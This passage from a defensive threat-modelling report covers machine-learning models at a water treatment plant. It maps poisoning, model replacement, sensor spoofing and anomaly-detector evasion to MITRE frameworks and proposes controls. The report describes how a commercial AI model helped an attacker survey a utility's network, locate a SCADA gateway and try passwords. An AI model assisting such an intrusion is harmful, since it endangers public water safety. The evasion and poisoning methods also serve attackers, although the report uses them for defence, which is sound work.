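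The SWaT results also include failures. Some tank levels approached their limits but did not cross them within 20 minutes, possibly because the training data contained too little about how those levels change. A well-run plant has few records of tanks close to overflowing, so a model trained on its data may be least accurate in the states an attacker wants to cause. None of the attacks reached an unsafe state undetected when Chen and colleagues turned on every check in SWaT's attack-detection system, but two did when only the checks on physical relationships were running.

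A process model also does not test whether the attacker's code works. In 2017, an error in malware at a Saudi oil and gas plant put the safety system into a fail-safe state and shut the plant down. Without the error, according to Cary and Cebul, the attackers could have caused physical damage. To find such an error, an attacker needs to test the code on the right controller or an accurate imitation of it.

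The table sets out what stolen material can and cannot replace:

| What the attacker has to test | Useful stolen material | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the detector stays silent | The detector and normal readings | Alarms outside the detector; any later version of the model |
| Whether an altered dosing model gives the planned dose | The model, its supporting files and past river readings | How operators react |
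| How the water and equipment respond | Historian data or a digital twin | Rare conditions, mechanical safeguards and sensors the historian does not record |
| Whether code runs on a controller | The controller's program and settings | Most of the behaviour of the real device |

The attack on the example plant avoids much of the work in the last row. The corrupted dosing model already has permission to write setpoints in the correct format, so the attacker does not have to write code for the dosing PLC. Stolen models and data could greatly reduce the work in Stage 2 for attacks of this kind, but the reduction is smaller for an attack that has to break equipment or defeat a safety system.

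In 2020, Cary and Cebul expected only advanced attackers to benefit, because an attacker still has to steal the data, understand industrial protocols and place code in the right part of the network. AI tools can now write much of the code for training a model on a table of sensor readings, so this part of the work probably takes less skill now. The attacker still has to find information such as piping diagrams, which these tools cannot supply.

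A stolen copy of the detector also becomes less useful when the plant retrains it. If the attacker tests false readings against the March version and the plant installs a new version in June, the readings may set off an alarm. Retraining is less of an obstacle if the attacker can predict the schedule, particularly if they still have access and can copy the new version.

Attackers can also collect process data by querying devices directly. MITRE's *Monitor Process State* (2020) says that preventive controls cannot easily stop this, because it uses normal system features. Its detection advice, updated in October 2026, is to check whether the device making the requests has a legitimate reason to make them. A high volume of requests alone is not enough for an alert. At the example plant, the export job's account should be the only one that regularly reads two years of historian data.

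In *Webs of Deception*, Niskin (2025) used the kill chain to evaluate security controls for small industrial operators and identified three deception tactics that were simple to set up. The example plant could apply the idea by storing a fake training set next to the real one. No legitimate job would read the fake set, so any account that opened it would warrant immediate investigation.

### Where the order fails

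The kill chain runs from intrusion to development, testing and attack. The way plants train, share and replace models can change the order of these steps or remove some of them. The following cases are deductions from these practices, not recorded industrial incidents.

Poisoned data may arrive before any intrusion. A contractor with a valid account can file false maintenance tickets, and someone with access to a remote sensor can falsify readings for weeks. Neither has to break into the plant's network. If a vendor trains a model partly on other customers' data, poisoned records may predate the plant's decision to buy the product.

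An attacker who compromises a vendor's model may bypass Stage 1. An engineer at the plant downloads the model through the approved channel, confirms that its signature is valid and installs it on the application server at level 3. The attacker has not sent the plant a phishing email or stolen any of its passwords, and may have no connection to its network, so a defender who watches for the Stage 1 phases will find nothing to interrupt.

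Retraining can carry out the attack later, with no command from the attacker. Suppose an intruder edits the dosing model's training set on March 3. The plant discovers the intruder on March 10, closes the account and rebuilds the server, but restores the edited training set from a backup made on March 8. The vendor uses it to train a new model in April. The plant installs the model in May, but the attack doesn't affect the water until the river turns muddy in November. Under the kill chain, the attack would count as stopped in Stage 1, even though it affected the water eight months later.

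This delay somewhat reduces the attacker's control. The attacker cannot fully validate the attack in March, because the April model will also depend on readings that do not exist yet and on cleaning decisions that the data engineer has not made. An attacker who wants a precise effect on a certain day would do better to replace the model file. There is little reason to stay on the network, however, if the attacker is content for the model to become unreliable eventually.

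One poisoned model may also reach many plants. MITRE's entry for Verify Attack describes an attacker who tests an attack once and then uses it against many devices that run copies of the same model. If the shared work costs *D* and adapting the attack to each of *n* plants costs *t*, the cost per plant is

*D* / *n* + *t*

Green and colleagues give good reasons to expect a large *t* for an ordinary attack on a process. But a shared dosing model could make *t* very small for the initiating attack, because the vendor has already adapted the model to each site. The attacker would still have to falsify each plant's readings separately to hide the result, so independent chlorine measurements limit this attack at every plant that has them.

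### How much the original model allows for

Assante and Lee treat the order as flexible. They write that an attacker can skip Stage 1 if the plant has control equipment on the open internet, or if a compromised third party holds enough information about the process. An attacker may also carry out Stage 1 against a supplier. In their account of Havex, the intrusion into the vendors' websites has its own kill chain, which supports the later intrusions into plants. They also allow for an attacker who prepares a weapon for many targets and chooses among them after getting in.

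This covers the poisoned vendor model well. The analyst can draw one kill chain for the vendor and another for the plant, and connect them where the engineer installs the model. If the model reaches many plants, the vendor's chain can branch to each customer. False data from a contractor fit less well, although an analyst could treat the contractor as a compromised supplier.

Delayed execution also has some precedent in Stuxnet, which checked whether the process was in a particular state before acting and could work without constant instructions from outside. But Stuxnet's code was present at Natanz while it waited, so a thorough search could have found it. In the retraining example, there is no malicious program to find between March and April, only some altered numbers in a training set. The vendor's training job then builds the harmful model, and the plant's engineer installs it.

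The original model therefore handles a change in where the attack starts better than a change in who carries out its later steps. An analyst could stretch "install" and "execute" to include normal retraining, but the chain still wouldn't show that the attack remains in place after the intruder is removed. If half the steps happen at a vendor or in a trusted scheduled job, the plant also has fewer chances to notice the attacker than the diagram suggests.

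### A parallel track for the model's life cycle

A team can keep the kill chain, which describes the attacker's steps, and draw the life cycle of the model and its data beside it. The team can then draw a line between the two wherever an attacker's action changes or copies something in the life cycle.

| Life-cycle step | What an attacker could do | Does it require an intrusion at the plant? | What the plant should record |
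|---|---|---|---|
| Collect and store readings | Falsify a sensor; edit the historian | Not for an exposed sensor | Source and time of each reading; changes to stored values |
| Clean and label | File false tickets; change the cleaning rules | Not for a contractor with a valid account | Who deleted or relabelled data, and why |
| Train | Alter the data, software or model | Not if the vendor trains the model | Training date, dates covered and hash of the training set |
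| Approve and install | Replace the model or its supporting files | Not if the vendor's copy is already corrupted | Test results, approver and file hashes |
| Run | Falsify live readings; copy the model | Usually | Inputs, outputs and accounts that read the model file |
| Retrain | Nothing, if earlier changes are still in the data | No | Which old records the new version uses |

For each threat, the team should record when the attacker last needs access and when the harm could begin. In the walk-through attack these times overlap, because the attacker must keep control of the gateway while the dose is low. In the retraining example they are eight months apart. A large gap means responders cannot end the attack just by removing the intruder.

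The second track also changes the response to an intrusion. Staff should list every record the intruder could have changed, including old ones. An intruder with administrator rights on the historian for one week in March could have edited readings from the previous two years. Any model trained on those records is suspect until the plant has checked them against a copy the intruder could not reach, or retrained the model on data it trusts.

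When a vendor trains the model, the plant cannot fill in the whole track alone. It needs the vendor to report any intrusion into the training environment, with the dates and the model versions affected. An intrusion at the vendor in April may affect a model file that the plant installs in May, after the vendor has repaired its servers.

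## Threats the frameworks cannot express

Local sub-entries make up for the ML assets missing from ATT&CK, and the life-cycle track covers attacks that don't follow the order of the kill chain. Some threats still fit poorly because the catalogues mostly describe an adversary who does something to a computer, a message or a file. At the example plant, problems can also start in the river, in a worn meter or in the interaction between two models that both work as designed.

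### An attack that touches no computer

The plant's cloudiness sensor is indoors, and a small pipe carries river water past it. If someone with access to the pipe feeds clean water into it while the river is muddy, the sensor correctly measures the clean water. The PLC and the gateway pass on the reading unchanged, and the dosing model sets a dose of 1.6 milligrams per litre when the river water needs 2.6.

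Unauthorized Message: Reporting Message is the nearest ICS technique, but every message in this case is authentic. All five mitigations that MITRE lists for the technique authenticate messages or restrict who can send them. Its nine targeted assets include the control server and the safety controller but not field I/O, the asset that covers sensors.

The detection advice has a similar gap. One of MITRE's analytics compares a device's reading with an independent measurement of the same quantity, which is the right test for this attack, but it also requires a hardware address that doesn't match the device. Clean water in the pipe would make the readings disagree without changing the address, so the analytic would miss it. For sensors that outsiders can reach, the plant should run the comparison without the address condition and accept more false alarms from badly calibrated instruments.

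ATLAS covers an attack through the sampling pipe under *Physical Environment Access*, the entry for adversaries who influence a model through access to the place where its data come from. A second entry, *Physical Countermeasures*, covers objects an attacker might prepare, such as printed patterns that confuse a model or laser pointers that degrade a sensor. D3FEND lists no artifacts (digital objects that a defence could monitor) for either entry, so they offer little help with detection.

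The problem also extends beyond ML. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) considers an attacker who can spoof readings remotely or tamper with a sensor by hand. In its example of false data, the reported tank level rises while the real level stays the same, so the controller keeps pumping until the tank is empty and the pump may burn out. This can happen in an ordinary control loop, which is a good argument for an entry in the ICS matrix too.

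An attacker could also tamper with a sensor before the plant buys it. *SenTrojan* (2026) describes malicious changes to a sensor's analog circuits that an attacker later activates with a physical signal, without digital access to the victim's system. One of its two designs adjusts existing components instead of adding logic to detect the signal, so an inspector looking for an extra part might find nothing. The team can map the altered sensor to the ICS technique Supply Chain Compromise and the signal to Physical Environment Access.

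Operators can address this by recording who can physically reach each sensor and its sampling pipe, and by finding a measurement elsewhere that the same person could not easily change. The example plant could use its filters, because muddy water clogs them faster. If they clog in 8 hours instead of the usual 24 while the sensor reports a clear river, a technician should test the river by hand. This check works better if the dosing model doesn't use the filter pressure, because an attacker who has studied only the model won't know to falsify that reading.

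### Drift, wear and slow poisoning

In the earlier poisoning example, an intruder raised the detector's baseline for night-time flow from 40 to 43 cubic metres an hour over ten weeks. The same readings could come from a growing town or a worn meter. A reported value is the sum of the true value and an error:

*y*(reported) = *y*(true) + Δ

*zkSTAR* (2025), a paper on detecting attacks in infrastructure networks, uses a single error term like Δ for both calibration errors and deliberate manipulation. *Graph-Native Attention Acceleration for Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) models sensor attacks as a constant offset, such as 2 °C, or a gradual drift. A worn sensor can produce either pattern. If a detector receives only the reported values, no algorithm can distinguish a fault from an attack that produces identical data.

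Engineers have good reason to suspect wear first. Control Global's *False process sensor data can be catastrophic but are not adequately addressed* describes a factory where more than half of the process sensors were inoperable or out of calibration, and the SCADA system had not detected the problem. This is one case from a trade-press column, so it doesn't show how common such faults are.

To tell the causes apart, the plant needs evidence from outside the data stream:

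| Extra evidence | What it can separate |
|---|---|
| Tank level or a second flow meter | A real change in demand from a false reading |
| Calibration test on the meter | A worn meter from a signal that someone alters further along |
| Meter's own display compared with the historian | An error in the meter from one introduced after it |
| Timing of the increases | Gradual wear from steps that follow each update of the baseline |

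The timing matters because the intruder in the poisoning example had to raise the false readings each time the baseline moved, while a worn meter's errors are unlikely to follow the retraining schedule.

Suppose engineers initially consider wear 100 times as likely as tampering. The rising readings don't change those odds, because both causes explain them equally well. The engineers then test the meter and find it accurate. If a worn meter would pass the test 5% of the time, and a sound meter with a falsified signal 95% of the time, the new odds are

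100 × 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 5.3

Wear is still more likely, by about 5 to 1, but at those odds the engineers should inspect the data gateway. These probabilities are invented, and a real plant could only estimate them roughly.

Sometimes the available evidence cannot establish the cause. If a contractor deliberately miscalibrates the meter, a test will show that it reads high, just as it might after years of wear. MITRE's analytics for false reports might not help, because they suppress activity that fully matches approved maintenance. The maintenance log could show who calibrated the meter, but not whether the error was deliberate. In other cases, the plant may have thrown the meter away before anyone became suspicious. The team should then record the cause as undetermined, and keep replaced instruments for a few months in future.

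Plant staff can often respond without knowing the cause, by stopping retraining, returning to the fixed reference and recalibrating the meter. But the cause affects how far they should investigate, because wear is usually confined to one instrument, while an intruder who altered one signal may have altered others.

### Attacks that succeed some of the time

Neither an ATT&CK entry nor an ATLAS maturity label gives a success rate. This omission matters for attacks on models, because the same attack can go unnoticed one day and set off an alarm the next. It matters little for a stolen password, which usually either works or doesn't.

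Suppose the anomaly detector checks the tank level every ten minutes and raises an alarm if the residual exceeds 10 cm. An intruder's false readings produce an average residual of 8 cm, and the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 2 cm. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the chance of passing one check without an alarm is

Φ((10 − 8) / 2) = Φ(1) ≈ 0.841

where Φ(*k*) is the probability that a normally distributed value falls less than *k* standard deviations above its average. An attack that lasts two hours has to pass 12 checks. If the checks are independent, the chance is 0.841¹², or about 13%. Small changes in the conditions make a large difference:

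| Alarm threshold | Noise (standard deviation) | Average residual | Chance of no alarm in two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 2 cm | 8 cm | 13% |
| 12 cm | 2 cm | 8 cm | 76% |
| 10 cm | 2 cm | 5 cm | 93% |
| 10 cm | 4 cm | 8 cm | 1% |
| 16 cm | 4 cm | 8 cm | 76% |

In the fourth row, heavier noise makes the attack easier to detect but also causes almost two false alarms a day. If operators raise the threshold to 16 cm to stop the false alarms, the attacker's chance returns to 76%.

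The number of sensors the attacker controls also matters. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) cites an experiment by Zizzo and colleagues in which attackers had to control an average of 2.87 of the 12 monitored sensors to hide attacks on SWaT. The paper itself studies attackers who change when network messages arrive but leave the values unchanged. Testing a detector only with false values therefore doesn't show how well it handles false timing.

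Every technique, including phishing, has a success rate, and MITRE never designed ATT&CK to measure it. But a team can usually treat one successful phishing email as a break-in, whereas an attack on a model can succeed to different degrees. In the table, the attacker who accepts a residual of 5 cm will probably stay hidden and shift the level by 60 cm in two hours, while the one who tries for 96 cm will probably set off an alarm.

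The team can add test results to its own copy of each mapping. Each result should include the model version, the threshold, the state of the plant, the sensors the attacker controlled, what counted as success, and the number of attempts and successes. Without these details, nobody can tell whether a result still applies after retraining.

### A wrong prediction that changes nothing

Suppose the dosing model is in advisory mode and recommends 1.6 milligrams per litre at 10:00. The operator tests the muddy water by hand and enters 2.6 instead. If an attacker caused the error, ATLAS has an entry for the method. The ICS matrix has no Impact entry for the wrong recommendation, because it didn't affect the water. The 12 Impact techniques that MITRE listed in that matrix as of June 2026 describe consequences for the plant, not errors in a prediction.

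Leaving out model errors is mostly a good thing, because all models make errors and a matrix that counted each one as an impact would fill up with harmless events. It also keeps the team's attention on output authority.

The rule works less well for a model that warns of rare faults. If an attacker disables the burst-pipe detector in March and no pipe bursts until July, the process shows no effect for four months, but the plant has less protection the whole time. ATT&CK can record this harm under its Impact technique Loss of Protection, which covers compromised functions that should prevent the effects of faults. The team could use this technique if the plant relies on the detector for protection, with a note that the detector can only alert people.

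Software can also use a prediction that a person rejected. If the historian stores the recommended dose of 1.6 and the vendor's training job later treats it as a good example, the rejected dose will influence the next model. For every serious error, the team should record when the output became wrong, when a person or program first used it, and when the process changed. If the operator had entered 1.6 at 10:20, the plant would have had 20 minutes to catch the mistake. After that, at 300 cubic metres an hour, 50 cubic metres of underdosed water would have entered the tank every ten minutes.

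### Failures without an attacker

Alexander and colleagues deliberately wrote ATT&CK for ICS from the adversary's perspective, so it has no tactics or techniques for accidents. But at a water treatment plant, the water is equally unsafe whether an intruder or a software fault lowered the chemical dose.

MITRE's "failure scenario development" is the practice of working out how an attacker could reproduce a past equipment failure or operating error, so it links accidental failures to attacks. Alexander and colleagues suggest that it can also help security staff and engineers talk to each other. A plant that uses ML should keep the accidental version of each scenario as well, because it may be more likely than the attack.

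Engineers already have methods for finding such scenarios. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a process section by section and applies guide words such as "no", "less" and "late" to each quantity. It can treat a model's output as one more quantity:

| Guide word | Deviation in the dosing model's output | Possible accident | Attack with the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
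| No | No new dose arrives | The server crashes | An intruder overloads the server |
| Less | Dose too low for muddy water | Training data include few muddy days | Someone feeds clean water into the sampling pipe |
| More | Dose too high for clear water | Dirt on the sensor looks like cloudy water | An intruder falsifies the cloudiness reading |
| Late | Dose suits water that has already passed | The network is slow | An intruder delays messages |

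HAZOP is a good starting point for a small waterworks because the engineers there may already know it. But a team that considers one deviation at a time can miss combinations, or dismiss them as too unlikely. If two instruments fail independently, each 1% of the time, both should be wrong only 0.01% of the time. But an intruder on the data gateway can falsify both at once. The team should reconsider any double failure it dismissed if one account or device can affect both instruments.

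**Over-reliance.** Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at MIT, treats safety as a control problem. Analysts diagram every controller, including people, with the actions each can take and the feedback each receives. They then ask when an action would be unsafe because it is missing, wrong for the conditions, badly timed, or too short or too long.

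At the example plant, an operator who approves a dose of 1.6 while the river is muddy takes an unsafe action. An analyst using STPA then looks for reasons a competent person might do that. The last 200 recommendations may have been correct, or approving may take a single click while rejecting requires a written explanation. The plant could make the two choices equally easy and sometimes ask operators to choose a dose before they see the model's. These changes would also help against an attacker, but a security team looking for techniques to block would probably not think of them.

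**Interacting models.** Suppose the plant adds a model that schedules pumps to save electricity. It lets the tank fall from 3 metres to 1.5 when power is expensive, which halves the time the water spends in contact with chlorine from 150 minutes to 75. Engineers often judge disinfection by multiplying chlorine concentration by contact time. Ignoring the chlorine that the water uses up, a dose of 1.6 milligrams per litre gives

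1.6 × 150 = 240 with the tank at 3 metres

1.6 × 75 = 120 with the tank at 1.5 metres

Restoring the original value would take a dose of 3.2, which the PLC would reject because its limit is 3. The dosing model would not request that dose anyway, because it doesn't use the tank level. Each model does what its designers intended and every reading is correct, but the water still gets half the disinfection. An STPA diagram would show two controllers affecting the same hazard without sharing information. An attacker could cause the same problem by lowering the tank's level setpoint, which the ICS matrix covers as Modify Parameter.

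Consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering, a method from Idaho National Laboratory, starts with the few outcomes a plant cannot accept. The team works backwards to the systems an attacker would need and looks for engineering changes that would prevent those outcomes. Since the method assumes a capable attacker, it is less useful for finding minor accidents. However, its engineering changes can protect against accidents as well as attacks. For example, a valve that stops water from leaving the plant when an independent sensor detects too little chlorine works whatever caused the shortage.

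These methods don't explain how an intruder steals a password or hides in a network, so they cannot replace ATT&CK or ATLAS. The team can give each hazard scenario an identifier and attach a mapping where an attacker could cause it. A scenario with no plausible attacker stays on the list without a mapping.

### What a fully coloured matrix hides

Security teams often colour an ATT&CK matrix to show which techniques they can detect or block. This helps them find gaps, but a coloured cell may mean only that somebody has written a rule. For v20, MITRE counts 106 detection strategies in the ICS matrix and 104 techniques and sub-techniques, or about one strategy each, so a team could colour nearly every cell by copying MITRE's advice.

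Much of the published information on attacks lacks the detail needed to write a working detection rule. In *An Evidence-Driven Analysis of Threat Information Sharing Challenges for Industrial Control Systems*, Hahn, Krief and colleagues (2025) examined 196 examples of 22 ICS malware families using ATT&CK techniques. They used a language model to extract 361 observables, which are traces a defender could look for. Only 87, or 24%, had enough technical detail to develop a detection. STIX, a standard format for sharing threat information, had no way to represent 69 of them.

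Evidence on how well ATT&CK-based defences work is also limited. *SoK* (Roy, Panaousis and colleagues, 2023), a review of research on ATT&CK, found a lack of studies testing whether the framework improves intrusion detection in real-world settings, and a need for metrics to judge defences against specific techniques. *MITRE ATT&CK Applications in Cybersecurity and The Way Forward* (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 417 papers and classed 126 as work on threat intelligence, compared with 25 on intrusion detection systems. One of the tools it describes, a network traffic classifier, covers only 13 techniques.

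A single cell can also contain attacks that need different defences. The example plant might colour Unauthorized Message: Reporting Message because it has an alert for unknown senders. Four ways to falsify a reading could end up in that cell:

| How the reading becomes false | Does the alert work? |
|---|---|
| An unknown device sends it | Yes |
| An intruder on the data gateway changes it | No |
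| An intruder tampers with the sensor | No |
| Someone feeds clean water into the sampling pipe | No |

The last case barely belongs there, but a team that doesn't use ATLAS may have nowhere else to put it. The plant should colour each data path separately and use different colours for "rule exists" and "test passed". It should also show the date and model version of each test, since retraining can invalidate the result. Hazards with no attacker need their own list because the matrix cannot represent them.

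### Records the plant would need

ATT&CK uses the term "data component" for a type of record that can help detect a technique. The ICS matrix has 36, and none is specific to models, training data or inference. Several can still hold part of what the plant needs:

| ML record | Closest data component | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model inputs | Process History/Live Data | The values the model received after conversion and cleaning |
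| Detector outputs | Process/Event Alarm | Residuals and thresholds when no alarm sounded |
| Dosing outputs | Process History/Live Data | Recommendations that the operator changed or rejected |
| Model version | Software; File Metadata | The training set, cleaning rules and test results behind it |
| Changes to training data | File Modification | The reason for each deletion or new label |
| Assistant's activity | Application Log Content | Whether staff acted on an answer |

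MITRE says the Software component covers versions and hashes of programs on a device, so a team could reasonably record a model file there. MITRE's *Process/Event Alarm* (2022) includes a check for alarms that change to "suppressed" without a matching operator, but that check would not help with a detector that never raised the alarm.

MITRE's *Process History/Live Data* (2022), updated in October 2026, suggests several useful checks, such as looking for readings that stay improbably steady while the process changes. Another check compares a value with its rolling baseline after a suspicious write. Slow poisoning could pass the baseline check because the baseline moves with the false readings, and a tampered sensor causes no suspicious write to trigger it.

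MITRE's logging guidance is more detailed for the assistant, which can only provide information, than for the dosing model, which can change the chlorine dose. *Application Log Content* (2021) now lists logs from cloud language-model services, including model inputs and an agent's queries to a knowledge base. It also lists logs of unusual historian queries, but none from a numerical model running on a plant's own server.

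The plant can fill most of the gap by logging one line for each output. The line should contain the time, the model's hash, the exact inputs, the output, any alarm threshold, and whether someone accepted, changed or rejected the result. A dosing model that runs once a minute would produce 525,600 lines a year. At 200 bytes each, that is about 105 megabytes, which even a small waterworks can store. The account the model runs under should be able to add lines but not change them.

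After a suspicious dose, an engineer can feed the logged inputs into a saved copy of the approved model. If the copy gives a different dose, someone may have replaced the running model or its supporting files. If it gives the same dose, the engineer should check the sensors and the training data next.

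## Ranking the threats and choosing controls

A small waterworks can't defend equally against every attack in its threat model, so the team has to rank them. The ranking depends on how likely each attack is, how much harm it would do and what would still stop the harm if the attack worked. Of the three, likelihood has the least evidence, and most of that evidence is about attackers who use AI rather than attacks on a plant's own models.

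### What attackers have done with AI

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker used commercial AI tools to break into 11 Mexican government organisations and a water utility, according to *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* by Dragos, which sells OT security products. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files from the campaign, mostly AI-generated malicious scripts. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and write tools for it, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data.

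The attacker entered the utility's office network in January and told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway and a SCADA management platform. It identified the server as a possible route to the plant, although the attacker had given it no information about control systems. Claude then tried a long list of default and utility-specific passwords on the server's login page. None worked, and Dragos saw no evidence that the attacker reached the OT network.

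In the example plant, a gateway of this type supplies the models with their readings, so an intruder who guessed its password might be able to falsify the inputs of every model that relies on it. Dragos found no new techniques against control systems in the campaign. Claude saved the attacker time and supplied OT knowledge the attacker lacked. Dragos notes that far more attackers know IT than OT, so this kind of help could increase the number who try to enter a plant.

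In August 2026, five US agencies warned of a campaign against Siemens controllers (NSA, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, 2026). The attackers search the internet for poorly protected PLCs and use AI to write scripts that look like ordinary monitoring software. The scripts can read and change a PLC's memory, configuration and program. The agencies believe the attackers are studying their targets and refining their methods to prepare for later disruption. This corresponds to development work in Stage 2 of the ICS Cyber Kill Chain. Water is among the most targeted sectors. The agencies don't report any physical damage or name the attackers, but a security vendor's briefing, Anomali's *When AI Meets Industrial Control Systems* (2026), links the campaign to Iran. The briefing gives the advisory's number as AA26-231A.

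Laboratory tests by Booz Allen, a consulting firm that sells cyber defence, show how fast such attacks could become. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios in an isolated OT laboratory. They got from a compromised perimeter to the control network in just over 16 minutes, whereas Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, reports that they had also manipulated equipment by then. A plant whose staff read the logs each morning could learn of such an attack hours too late, which is a good reason to prefer controls that work without human monitoring.

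In all three cases the attacker used AI as a tool, and none is a confirmed attack on a model that a plant was running. The thefts of cloud credentials through MLflow came closer because they hit ML infrastructure, but they are not evidence that anyone altered a dosing model. Anomali reports that CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws also includes one in Ray, another ML platform.

The cases therefore support a higher estimate for ordinary intrusions, which most attacks on the example plant's models require. They provide little evidence of what an intruder would do after reaching a model. NSA and its partners mapped the Siemens campaign to the two ATT&CK matrices without using ATLAS, which is consistent with the decision rule.

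### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Much of the research on evasion assumes that attackers use a model's gradient, the rate at which its output changes as each input changes. Suppose the dosing model lowers its dose by 0.02 milligrams per litre for each unit that cloudiness falls, and by 0.005 for each degree that temperature falls. To lower the dose by 1 milligram per litre, an attacker would have to lower the cloudiness reading by 50 units or the temperature reading by 200 degrees. A 200-degree drop is impossible, so an attacker who knows the gradient would target the cloudiness sensor.

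A water engineer could have guessed that without any calculation. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar argument about ML in general. Apruzzese and colleagues summarised it at a 2023 conference, saying that "actual attackers use simple tactics" against ML systems despite the many powerful algorithms in research papers.

Later papers mostly agree. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) applies the argument to software that looks for attacks in network traffic, particularly if it keeps retraining. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives three reasons why gradient-based attacks on such software are impractical. Attackers cannot see inside the deployed model, outsiders cannot normally query it, and the features of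 network traffic depend on each other, so it is difficult to change one at will. The paper describes blind changes, which require no knowledge of the model, as more practical.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) acknowledges that real attackers may not use gradients, but notes that they could still evade a model by trial and error, making random changes to a file and keeping whichever one works best.

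These papers are about malware and network traffic, and their reasoning only partly applies to a plant. An intruder on the example plant's application server could copy the model file and calculate its gradients offline. AI tools have also reduced the effort. Claude wrote a 17,000-line attack program with 49 modules for the attacker in Mexico, and code to compute a gradient is short by comparison. Difficulty is now a weaker reason for attackers to avoid gradients, but they may still avoid them because simpler methods work. In the concealment experiments, blocking or shuffling readings defeated most detectors, and the attacker didn't need to know how the detectors worked.

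The team should therefore rank crude false readings above optimised ones, and both below stolen passwords, until it has better evidence. It should still test optimised attacks, because they show how badly a model could fail.

### Estimating how often an attack would succeed

Suppose the river is muddy and the dosing model is in automatic mode. An intruder who controls the data gateway can make the water look clear and well chlorinated, either crudely, by holding the cloudiness and chlorine readings constant, or better, by replaying matching readings from a clear day. Both methods lead the model to set the dose too low.

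The team estimates a 0.02 chance that someone takes over the gateway in a given year and tries one of these attacks. Operators often notice a flat line, so the crude attack has a 0.2 chance of going unnoticed. The replay has a 0.6 chance. If each attack is considered separately, the yearly chance of success is

held readings: 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004, or about once in 250 years

replayed readings: 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012, or about once in 83 years

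These numbers are illustrative, but their order is more reliable than their values. Both calculations start with the same 0.02 chance of intrusion, so the replay comes out three times as likely to succeed whatever that chance is. If AI tools double it to 0.04, for example, the results become 0.008 and 0.024. The team should therefore spend its time on the estimates that differ between threats.

Threats that start elsewhere are harder to compare. If the vendor has a 0.001 chance per year of delivering a poisoned model and the plant would miss it 90% of the time, the result is 0.0009, well below both attacks on the gateway. If the yearly chance is 0.01 instead, the result is 0.009, which is above the crude attack but below the replay. Nobody can measure the vendor's risk that precisely, so the team should record a range for each estimate and note where the order changes.

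Published forecasts don't solve this problem. Anomali gave a 50% chance that attackers would use flaws in MLflow or Ray to move into production AI systems within 14 days, but did not explain how it reached that figure. Even a good forecast of this kind would give the chance of an attack somewhere in the world, not the chance at one waterworks.

The team should rank threats by harm first and likelihood second. It could sort them into those that could injure people, those that could damage equipment and those that would only waste time, then rank by likelihood within each group. A monthly nuisance would then rank below unsafe water that might reach the town once in 83 years. The managers responsible for the water supply should decide how much of that risk to accept.

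### Interlocks and shared sensors

An interlock is a device that blocks an unsafe action regardless of what the control system requests. Suppose the plant installs the low-chlorine outlet valve from the earlier example, with its own sensor, and that this interlock fails once in every 100 times it has to act. If the attack has no effect on the interlock, the chance that unsafe water leaves the plant falls a hundredfold:

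| Attack | No interlock | Independent interlock | Interlock that uses the falsified chlorine reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held readings | 0.004 | 0.00004 | 0.004 |
| Replayed readings | 0.012 | 0.00012 | 0.012 |

The last column shows what happens if the installer saves money by connecting the valve to the plant's existing chlorine signal from the gateway. The intruder's false reading then keeps the valve open. The interlock may still work 99 times out of 100 when the chlorine pump breaks down, so routine tests would not reveal the problem.

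Partial sharing also matters. If *s* is the chance that an attack defeats the interlock along with everything else, the interlock fails during an attack with probability

*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.01

With *s* = 0.1, this is 0.109. The yearly chance for replayed readings becomes about 0.0013, which is 11 times the figure for a fully independent interlock. The interlock therefore reduces the risk only about ninefold, instead of a hundredfold.

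Two sensors can both give wrong readings if they share a cable, draw water from the same sampling pipe, or are calibrated with the same faulty test solution. A separate safety controller does not guarantee protection either, because NSA and its partners include Siemens safety controllers among the models under attack. The team should trace the whole path from the water to the valve and list everyone who can change any part of it.

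The interlock shouldn't depend on ML. CISA and its partners note that AI systems may not meet the rigorous safety standards that critical infrastructure requires. A fixed chlorine limit is also much easier to test. Its main drawback is that a false trip cuts off the town's water, including water for fighting fires, so the plant needs a procedure for checking the chlorine by hand and reopening the valve quickly.

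### Controls and what they cost

Giving the model less authority may be the cheapest control. CISA and its partners advise operators to consider whether established technology meets their needs before they adopt AI. In their fictional example, a company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead sets targets in advance, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. The example plant could set a similar target for chlorine savings. If automatic mode saves little chlorine compared with the PLC's flow-based method, the plant could return to advisory mode, where an operator can reject a bad dose.

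Ordinary security comes next. NSA and its partners put inventorying PLCs, applying security patches, taking PLCs off the internet and strengthening access controls near the top of their list. An attacker who can reach the dosing PLC from the internet has no reason to attack the model. Drawing on Dragos' 2026 report on OT security, SANS similarly concludes that attackers moved quickly through weakly segmented networks, while the same intrusions were "slower, louder, and easier to manage" in better-designed ones. This evidence comes from incident reviews rather than a controlled comparison, and better staff at the plants with good networks may explain some of the difference. It is still more direct than the evidence for most ML-specific controls.

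The table lists the main controls for the example plant by host asset. The costs are estimates for a small plant.

| Control | Host asset | What it limits | Delay or upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound-only data transfer | Firewall; data historian | Entry from the office network or the vendor's cloud | Staff carry in every model update; the vendor cannot repair faults remotely |
| Signed models | Application server | Replaced or altered model files | A few minutes per update; someone has to manage the keys |
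| Limits on setpoints | PLC | Extreme or sudden doses | Slower response to some real changes; a review each season |
| Independent sensors | Field I/O | False readings | Regular calibration; disagreements to investigate |
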